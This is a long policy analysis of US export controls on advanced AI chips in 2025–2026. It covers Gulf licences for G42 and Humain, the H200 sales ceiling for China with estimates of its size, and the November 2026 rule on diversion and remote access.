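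G42 and Humain got their own approvals on 19 November, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies and would monitor afterwards. The statement does not list the requirements.

The table sets these volumes beside the 2025 ceilings. Where the model is unknown, it assumes GB300s, so the last three rows are rough.

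| Volume | Basis | H100 equivalents | Times the 50,000 ceiling | Times the doubled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, licences under Biden | Company statement | 6,800 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Company statement | 19,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| G42, November 2025 | Official statement | 133,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Humain, November 2025 | Official statement | 133,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| G42's share, one year | Press reports | 379,000 | 8 | 4 |
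| All Emirati imports, one year | Press reports | 1.9 million | 38 | 19 |
| Humain's 600,000 chips | Company plan | 2.3 million | 45 | 23 |

A single approval for one company was thus larger than anything a whole country could have obtained through the doubling clause. It was close to the framework's limit for a validated company, under which G42 could have held 120,000 H100 equivalents in early 2026 and 170,000 a few months later. The announced volumes were much larger. Humain had approval for about 6% of the chips it said it wanted, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) described G42 as being in a similar position.

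Approving a small part at a time gave Washington leverage that the doubling clause did not. If either company misused its first 35,000 chips, BIS could refuse its next application before the company had received most of the chips it wanted.

### Licence-free access for the Emirates

BIS gave up much of that leverage over the Emirates in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of mostly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the Emirates is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their rules.

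By default the move would have ended the enforced licence requirement for AI chips going to any ordinary Emirati buyer. BIS therefore wrote an exception that kept the requirement in force, and then listed who was free of it:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

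The rule does not limit how many chips they can import. BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. BIS's general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone.

G42 and Core42 have these terms only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS says otherwise. In its explanation, BIS says it expects them to become American companies by then or apply for approval again. It does not specify whether becoming American requires a new headquarters, new owners or something else. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42, but the government agencies have no such deadline.

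Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Under the 2025 framework, either the Defense Department or the Energy Department could have blocked a company's validated status, but neither has a formal part in the new procedure. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over chips for companies like G42.

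Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Humain still needs licences.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Neither government has published a count of delivered chips. Humain's chief executive announced its first shipment of Nvidia chips on LinkedIn at the end of December 2025, without giving a number, according to the Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Humain also received 1,024 systems built around the AI100, a Qualcomm chip from 2019. Tom's Hardware suggested that Humain may have bought what was available, since the newest chips were on back order.

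In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of around 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts that would start before the end of the year. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are GB300s, this programme alone would equal about 100,000 H100 equivalents, the most a country could have had under the doubling clause.

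The Emirati ambassador in Washington announced a "first batch" of Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the campus was unveiled (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). Microsoft already had chips in the country, so the ambassador must have meant the first batch under the new arrangement.

Little of this was running in Abu Dhabi by November 2026. The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with several American partners and Japan's SoftBank. In May 2025 Reuters, carried by GDN Online, reported that the first part was expected to open in 2026 with 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, listed the site's current computing power as zero, although the latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI projected that the site would have the equivalent of 253,000 H100s once the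 first two buildings opened in December, and about 2 million when it reached one gigawatt in early 2028. Those two buildings are now complete and G42's data-centre company is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

G42's November licence would fill only about half of that space. Under the July rule it can fill the other half without asking.

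### The case for the deals

The supporters' best argument is that American companies will operate about four-fifths of the Emirati total, if the reported split holds. These companies can cut off a suspicious customer, and they have far more to lose in the United States than in Abu Dhabi. G42 has also accepted unusual scrutiny. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a shared monitoring system that "could allow" American officials to see whether anyone was using its clusters improperly. That would address remote access, which counting chips cannot detect. But the system had not yet been built when Helberg spoke, and nobody has published evidence of how well it works.

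The deals also kept Chinese suppliers out. The ambassador said the Emirates was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. But China had few chips to export, so the Emirates was unlikely to fill a five-gigawatt campus with Huawei chips even without the deals. Washington gained more from removing Chinese equipment and investments from G42, which it had achieved by 2024 while offering far fewer chips.

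The Middle East Institute (2026) calls the approach "compute diplomacy" and counts the precedent for later chip agreements among its benefits. A negotiated deal can be tailored to a country's particular risks, unlike a uniform ceiling of 50,000 chips, but these deals do not seem to have been. G42 and Humain received approval to buy the same number of chips on the same day, although their countries have different records, partners and plans. This looks more like an effort to avoid offending either government than the result of two risk assessments.

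The investment pledges of $1.4 trillion and $600 billion are easy to make and hard to check, and they do nothing to protect the chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The case against

A full year of Emirati imports at the reported rate would equal nearly three times the computing power that xAI held at the end of 2025. American companies would operate most of it, but on land where the Emirati government controls the police, the power supply and the border. The campus is also within Iran's reach. After Iran named it as a target, the Emirates decided to replace it with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. This should make the chips harder to destroy, but it will also give inspectors more places to visit.

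Diversion of chips to China was a worry from the start. Freifeld reports that G42's licences were also contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. BIS replies that it has an export control officer in the Emirates and works closely with the authorities there. One officer might keep track of a few large data centres, but the Emirates is also a busy trading hub, and BIS will no longer learn about most large buyers' orders from licence applications because those buyers are exempt.

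Some of the criticism concerns the president's own finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said in July 2026 that the member of the Emirati royal family behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She objected that the Commerce Department was now letting G42 receive chips without a licence and promising MGX favourable treatment. This does not prove that one was payment for the other. The administration had other reasons to be generous, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the rule as a reward for Emirati help in the war. A published formula, even a crude one like the 2025 ceiling, leaves much less room for such suspicion.

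All these objections are harder to answer because most of the terms are secret. Only the July rule has been published in full, and it covers only one of the two countries. The agreements between the governments, the assurances from G42 and the conditions on the November licences are unpublished. A foreign government that wanted the same terms would not know what to offer, and members of Congress have to judge the bargain from press releases. In November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, some members renewed their push to add chip-control bills to the annual defence law. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to checks on how buyers use the chips.

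### No known human-rights condition

None of the public documents contains a human-rights condition. The May 2025 announcement covers diversion and customer checks, and the November statement covers security and reporting. In the July rule, BIS says it will judge Emirati companies by American national-security and foreign-policy interests and by their ability to comply. Microsoft and G42's promise of "responsible" AI comes closest, but its public description does not mention surveillance or repression. The unpublished licence conditions may include a human-rights condition, but it would be odd for nobody to have announced it, since it would have been a useful reply to critics.

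The July rule also removed a human rights check. Officials are supposed to consider human rights when they review an application for a chip licence, but government agencies no longer have to apply. On a plain reading, this includes the Emirati police, who can now import any number of chips without that review.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, a few weeks after the licences for G42 and Humain, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, with a group of governments in Washington. Helberg led it. The declaration covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Its signatories pledge to cooperate on secure supplies and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign, and the Emirates followed in January 2026.

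Joining Pax Silica does not by itself bring a country chips. The declaration is not legally binding, allots no quantities and does not change anyone's licence requirements. The timing is also evidence against a direct exchange of signatures for chips. Microsoft, G42 and Humain all had their approvals before the declaration existed, and Japan and Britain had easy access to American chips long before that. When BIS explained its favourable treatment of the Emirates in July 2026, it cited the May 2025 framework, the military partnership, trade and the war with Iran, but not Pax Silica.

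Membership may still help a government that is negotiating for chips, because officials who decide case by case can give weight to whatever they like. But it would be relying on their goodwill, since the declaration gives it nothing to cite if BIS refuses.

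## A ceiling on chip sales to China tied to American sales

While American officials were negotiating chip volumes with the Gulf states, President Trump reopened the Chinese market. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200, released in 2024, has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) put the policy into effect in January. Like the 2025 framework, the rule sets a numerical ceiling, but it bases the ceiling on how many chips American customers have bought.

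### What an exporter has to certify

Officials used to apply a presumption of denial to H200s for China. They now decide case by case, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States, its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The presumption of denial still covers faster chips, other arms-embargoed countries and Chinese companies' data centres outside China. It also covers shipments to China from third countries, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States before going to China.

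To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that:

- exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of the TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application;
- the sale will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
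- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no restricted party will get remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, guards the site and has disclosed any planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
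- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

The list contains no human-rights condition. It does exclude companies on BIS's main blacklist, among them Hikvision.

Unlike in the 2025 framework, applications below the ceiling get no presumption of approval. Applications above 50% return to the old presumption of denial, which is slightly weaker than the 2025 policy of denial. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out that the administration could still approve sales above the limit or rewrite the rule. BIS did not set up a public count of the chips or explain how several exporters of the same model should share the allowance.

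### How an import tariff became an export fee

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips the day after BIS released its rule. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, but it applies to chips bound for China, and importers cannot reclaim it when the chips are re-exported. The laboratory test therefore also brings the chips into the United States, where customs officers can collect the tariff.

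*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that the arrangement might not survive a legal challenge, though Nvidia and AMD have little reason to bring one. It estimates that the 25% fee could raise at most about $6.75 billion, based on sales of a million chips at $27,000 each.

### Estimating the ceiling

Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales by country, so outsiders have to estimate the ceiling. CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and attributed two million of them to the H200. It then assumed that American buyers had taken 85%:

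2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of about 97,000 H200s. The same calculation adds roughly 41,000 H200 equivalents, for a total of about 890,000.

The 85% American share is the weakest input. CNAS took it from the distribution of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which may differ from the distribution of H200s. With two million chips sold, each percentage point of American share changes the ceiling by 10,000 chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used 75% and slightly higher sales in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). McGuire treated all two million as American purchases in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

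| Assumptions | Ceiling for China |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million H200s sold, 85% to American buyers | 637,500 |
| 2 million sold, 75% to American buyers | 750,000 |
| IFP: about 2.1 million sold, 75% to American buyers | 787,500 |
| CNAS: 2 million sold, 85% to American buyers | 850,000 |
| McGuire: 2 million sold, all to American buyers | 1,000,000 |
| CNAS: every eligible model, including the H100 | 2.3 million H200 equivalents |

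The last row makes the biggest difference. The H100 and several AMD chips fall within BIS's thresholds, and each has its own 50% allowance. CNAS guessed that the administration would approve only the two models on which it could collect the fee.

Researchers also disagreed about how fast the ceiling would rise. IAPS expected it to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, based on Nvidia's production in 2024. That would require American customers to buy another 300,000 of these chips every quarter. But IFP reports that combined worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers had moved on to newer chips. The ceiling was therefore much more likely to stay almost flat.

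### Relative and fixed ceilings

A relative ceiling limits a country to a share of another country's total, while a fixed ceiling limits it to a set amount. Suppose American customers buy two million chips in total by the end of the first year, and that total then triples every year, close to the historical growth rate that CNAS gives for American computing power. The table compares a 50% ceiling with a fixed ceiling of one million chips.

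| Year | American total | 50% ceiling | Fixed ceiling | Fixed ceiling as a share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 2 | 6 million | 3 million | 1 million | 17% |
| 3 | 18 million | 9 million | 1 million | 6% |

The relative ceiling guarantees the United States a two-to-one lead in these chips however fast the industry grows, so it works if Washington's aim is to stay ahead. It also never needs updating, unlike the computer thresholds of the 1990s. But it gives no protection against a danger that begins at a certain level of computing power. If nine million chips are enough to train a model that can design a biological weapon, China could train one even though the United States has 18 million. A fixed ceiling would at least delay that model.

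The H200 rule is a mixture of the two. BIS applies the 50% limit to each model separately, and Americans have nearly stopped buying the H200, so the ceiling is close to a fixed number. The ceiling would rise sharply if BIS allowed sales of a newer chip. McGuire calculates that the same formula applied to the GB300 could allow 2.5 million of them, or about 9.5 million H100 equivalents. The ratio covers only licensed exports, so it doesn't limit China's own chips, smuggled chips or the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

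The combined TPP of 850,000 H200s is 13.5 billion, 17 times the ceiling that BIS had set a year earlier for each middle-group country. That ceiling would have allowed India, which has about as many people as China, 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences. The comparison overstates China's advantage a little, because the 2025 ceiling left out validated companies and small orders, and Indian buyers could have used their allowance for newer chips that need less electricity. Still, on the assumptions used earlier for the 2025 ceiling, 850,000 H200s in one cluster could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 26 times the threshold above which BIS had wanted to keep models out of the middle group.

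### Licences without deliveries

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. BIS approved licences quickly, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publicly release licence records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved about a quarter of these, 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) places the approvals between December 2025 and May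 2026 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

The total is close to CNAS's estimate of 890,000. Officials may have approved licences until they reached the ceiling, but the published totals do not separate H200s from other models, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS's rule does not mention that list, and the Pentagon added some buyers to it only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to sell through possible fronts for chip smugglers.

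Few of the chips reached mainland China, because Beijing did not want them. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under Chinese licences granted case by case, but most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

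AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the American ceiling.

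Nvidia then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive a week earlier, announced the halt on 17 November but did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Beijing relents, the chips in Hong Kong could still reach the mainland quickly, unless Nvidia has kept control of them.

### The case for selling

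President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). ITIF expects sales to take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research into better chips and keep China's leading AI companies dependent on American technology. It opposes the 25% fee because the fee works against all three.

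Beijing seems to have kept the chips out because it accepted much of this reasoning. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Permitting sales cannot make China dependent on American chips if the Chinese government refuses to import them.

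Supporters can also point out that the H200 is an old chip. Even CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead would keep growing if exports to China stayed fixed while American computing power tripled every year.

### The case against

Critics think China would have gained too much computing power. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so another 890,000 would have more than tripled the supply of new chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates an increase of over 250%. The size of the gain depends on Chinese production, which is very uncertain. If Huawei makes the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations' generous forecast implies, the chips allowed under the ceiling would amount to less than a year of its output.

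A stronger objection is that enforcement is difficult. BIS relies on companies such as Alibaba to turn away military users, although Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces and security services. Military work is also spread widely through the private sector. CNAS cites a CSET study which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS adds that BIS has little leverage after delivery, because a company that has received hundreds of thousands of chips in one purchase may not need more. In the Gulf, by contrast, BIS initially licensed only a small part of what G42 and Humain wanted.

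The supply condition could have been the strictest part of the rule. IFP found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock, about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, would deprive American customers. New production was different, because factories were short of memory and packaging capacity. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 uses eight of the same type. If the supply of memory is fixed, each H200 for China means three-quarters of a B200 fewer for Americans. In trillions of 8-bit operations per second, the United States would lose:

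0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375

China would gain 1,979, so the American loss would be 1.7 times as large. This is an upper estimate, since memory makers can expand and Nvidia might have used the memory for something else. But it suggests that Nvidia could not honestly certify much new production. BIS approved more chips than Nvidia had in stock, so if most were H200s, BIS probably applied the condition less strictly than IFP recommended. McGuire had warned that the rule would block nearly all exports if officials followed it faithfully and address none of the dangers otherwise.

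### Bills in Congress

BIS borrowed the supply condition from the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones but failed in late 2025. Two more bills followed that December. The SAFE Chips Act aimed to curb exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip sales more like arms sales. The draft described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) would require the government to notify Congress before companies sold adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20, giving lawmakers a chance to block the sale.

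Roll Call (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, a week after BIS issued its rule. Fifteen other Republicans had co-sponsored the bill despite opposition from the White House. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, agreed with a post arguing that it would weaken Trump's bargaining position with China, according to ArcaMax. The committee also approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. In November, members of Congress were still trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence law.

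## The 2026 draft rule and the November 2026 rule

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the 2025 framework, two days before exporters had to start complying with it. BIS argued that the framework would hold back American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. It promised to repeal and replace the framework. The repeal took 18 months, and the rule that carried it out has no country ceiling and controls chips by destination and end user.

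### Eighteen months on the books

A US agency has to publish a new rule to repeal a regulation, and a press release is not enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not publish one until November 2026. In June 2026, § 742.6 of its regulations still required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS never explained the delay. It may have wanted to settle on a replacement before repealing a framework with some parts it meant to keep.

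An exporter who shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish bank without a licence in early 2026 was still breaking the regulation as written, and was protected only by a press release. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that it was, because BIS had suspended the framework for everyone. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not sent this one.

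The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the framework was still legally in force. It also warned that the government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory pursue shipments the current one had allowed. Companies could respond that they had relied on BIS's announcement. BIS continued not to enforce the framework.

Some companies made the opposite mistake and doubted whether older restrictions still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence for advanced chips, as they had since 2023.

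### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters reported that officials were discussing a draft rule with conditions that depended on the size of the order.

| Size of order | Proposed treatment | H100 equivalents at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 GB300s | Simple review, with some exemptions | 3,800 |
| Up to 200,000 GB300s | Preclearance before the licence application, with possible site visits | 758,000 |
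| More than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country | Agreement with the host government, including security promises and investment in American AI | None reported |

The simple review would have covered orders more than twice as large as a customer's yearly allowance under the 2025 small-order exception. The draft would have required agreements between governments only at about 15 times the old country ceiling. The November 2025 licences of G42 and Humain, for 35,000 GB300s each, would have fallen between these two thresholds, while Humain's plan to buy 600,000 chips would have needed an agreement. The draft looks like an attempt to turn the Gulf deals into a general rule. The Commerce Department said at the time that it was discussing how to formalise that approach and would not return to the 2025 framework.

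A system based on order size lets officials spend their time on the largest data centres, and it would not have offended Poland and Switzerland by giving them a lower rank. But it puts no limit on a country's total, and buyers can split their orders. A company that wanted 5,000 GB300s could have placed five orders of 1,000, unless BIS had added up orders from the same parent company. Smugglers already buy modest quantities through shell companies, so they would have had good reason to stay in the lowest band. The investment requirement would have brought money to the United States, but it would not have made chips harder to steal.

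The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later in March, and by July the administration had given up on a replacement.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is a separate effort. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign markets. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must still comply with export controls, including any licence requirements.

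The programme offers American public finance to help foreign buyers obtain American AI, while the draft would have asked the largest foreign buyers to invest in the United States. The combination is awkward, but the two policies could have made sense for different customers, since a government that needs a loan to buy chips is unlikely to order 200,000 of them.

### What the November rule removed

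The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is strange because BIS is the agency in charge of export rules. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, and the rule applies it to the same kinds of chips as before.

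The repeal removed the country ceilings, the small-order exception, the exception for allied companies and the list of 18 favoured allies, according to Gayed. It also removed the licence requirement for model weights, so an American developer can now generally send an unpublished model's weights abroad without this kind of licence.

BIS kept two parts of the framework: the exemption for chips that companies use to develop and manufacture other equipment, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips (client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026).

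The older validated end user programme for China and India does not depend on the 2025 framework, and Gayed lists none of that programme's provisions among those removed. The position for data centres is less clear. Gayed writes in one place that BIS removed the whole data-centre framework from § 748.15, and in others that it removed the caps. Gayed's most specific description fits the first reading, which would mean that no data-centre company can now apply for validated status. If BIS removed only what it had added in January 2025, the simpler October 2024 version would apply again.

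The new rule restores the 2023 licence requirements for Saudi Arabia and other countries where BIS had worried about diversion, and extends them to five more countries. The table shows how the rule changes the position of several buyers, assuming each wants 5,000 H100s and none has a parent company in an arms-embargoed country.

| Buyer | 2025 framework, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
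| Polish bank, in Poland | Licence, counted towards Poland's ceiling | No licence |
| Saudi telecoms company, in Saudi Arabia | Licence, counted towards the Saudi ceiling | Licence, with no ceiling |
| Malaysian telecoms company, in Malaysia | Licence, counted towards Malaysia's ceiling | Licence, with no ceiling |
| American cloud company, in Malaysia | Validated status or a licence | No licence, if the exporter reports the sale |

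The November rule is stricter in practice than what came before, because BIS had never enforced the worldwide requirement. The Malaysian company could import its chips freely until November and now has to apply. The rule is still a large relaxation on paper, and Gayed, who writes for investors, presents it as deregulation.

### Licences for five countries

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason for choosing them. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records makes Malaysia an obvious candidate. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, which should allow a faster response when smugglers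 change routes.

An exporter doesn't need a licence if it files the required reports and the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. Large American cloud companies can therefore expand in Johor or Bangkok without waiting for approval, while their Malaysian and Thai competitors, and Japanese or German companies building there, have to apply. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting period starts on 1 December.

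The security argument for this is that US officials can question executives, demand records and prosecute far more easily with an American company than with one in Jakarta. But being based in the US doesn't guarantee that a company is honest. The largest alleged smuggling scheme so far involved employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and a smuggler might find it worthwhile to set up a front company with a real office in California. The reports will help only if someone at BIS checks them against where the chips actually are.

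BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their standing in the export-control system or blacklist the people involved. Under the 2025 framework, governments could get a larger quota for cooperating, whereas under the new rule they mostly avoid penalties. Such a threat has no downside for Washington until a government defies it, but restricting imports from Singapore over a few missing servers would be expensive for American companies too.

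Another change affects companies that design their own AI chips. Since the rules requiring chip factories to check their customers took effect, factories have had to presume that certain advanced designs are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Without this change, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might have ordered similar ones from a factory in another country.

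### Remote access above 12 million TPP

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because BIS had concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS confirmed in 2014.

BIS regulates chip rental through licences for the chips themselves, and has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to that company's subsidiaries. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so declining to ask does not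 exempt a seller. Officials review applications case by case.

BIS set the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

200 GB300s, at 60,000 TPP each, also reach the threshold. It is about 1.5% of the old country ceiling and less than half of what a single customer could have bought in a year under the small-order exception. At a sustained 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

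That is far too little computing power to train a leading model, but a low threshold makes it harder to build up a large amount by renting small amounts in many places. A Chinese developer that wanted 10,000 H100s would have to rent 750 or fewer at each of 14 data centres. If the threshold were ten times higher, two data centres would be enough. BIS also adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning that their operators have networked them to work as a single system and share data. This prevents a cloud company from avoiding the rule by dividing one customer's chips among several of its buildings.

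It is less clear whether BIS will add together the computing power supplied to several customers. Wiley's note describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, they use about 15.8 million TPP together, which is above the threshold, but only 1.6 million each. The operator of a data centre with many small Chinese customers needs to know which calculation BIS will use, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the method of aggregation in their comments.

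TPP also measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer could rent 700 H100s for a year and get 255,500 chip-days of computing without exceeding it, while renting 2,000 for one day would exceed it for only 2,000 chip-days. A limit on total operations would measure the danger better, but operators would have to meter and report every customer's work.

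The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos or products to show a user, which BIS considers less dangerous than general AI models. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, clearly benefits. But a chip used to rank videos can also help train a language model, and the owner of the data centre may be unable to tell which a customer is doing without looking at the customer's work.

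BIS applied the requirement to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Johor bought 5,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips from another owner. Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Many operators signed contracts that BIS's published opinions allowed at the time, and some operators may have no new American order for BIS to refuse.

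The control does not appear to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that have never left the United States, because it covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centres. A company that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore try to rent one in Virginia. American officials may prefer that, since they can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily, but the Chinese developer would still have the computing power.

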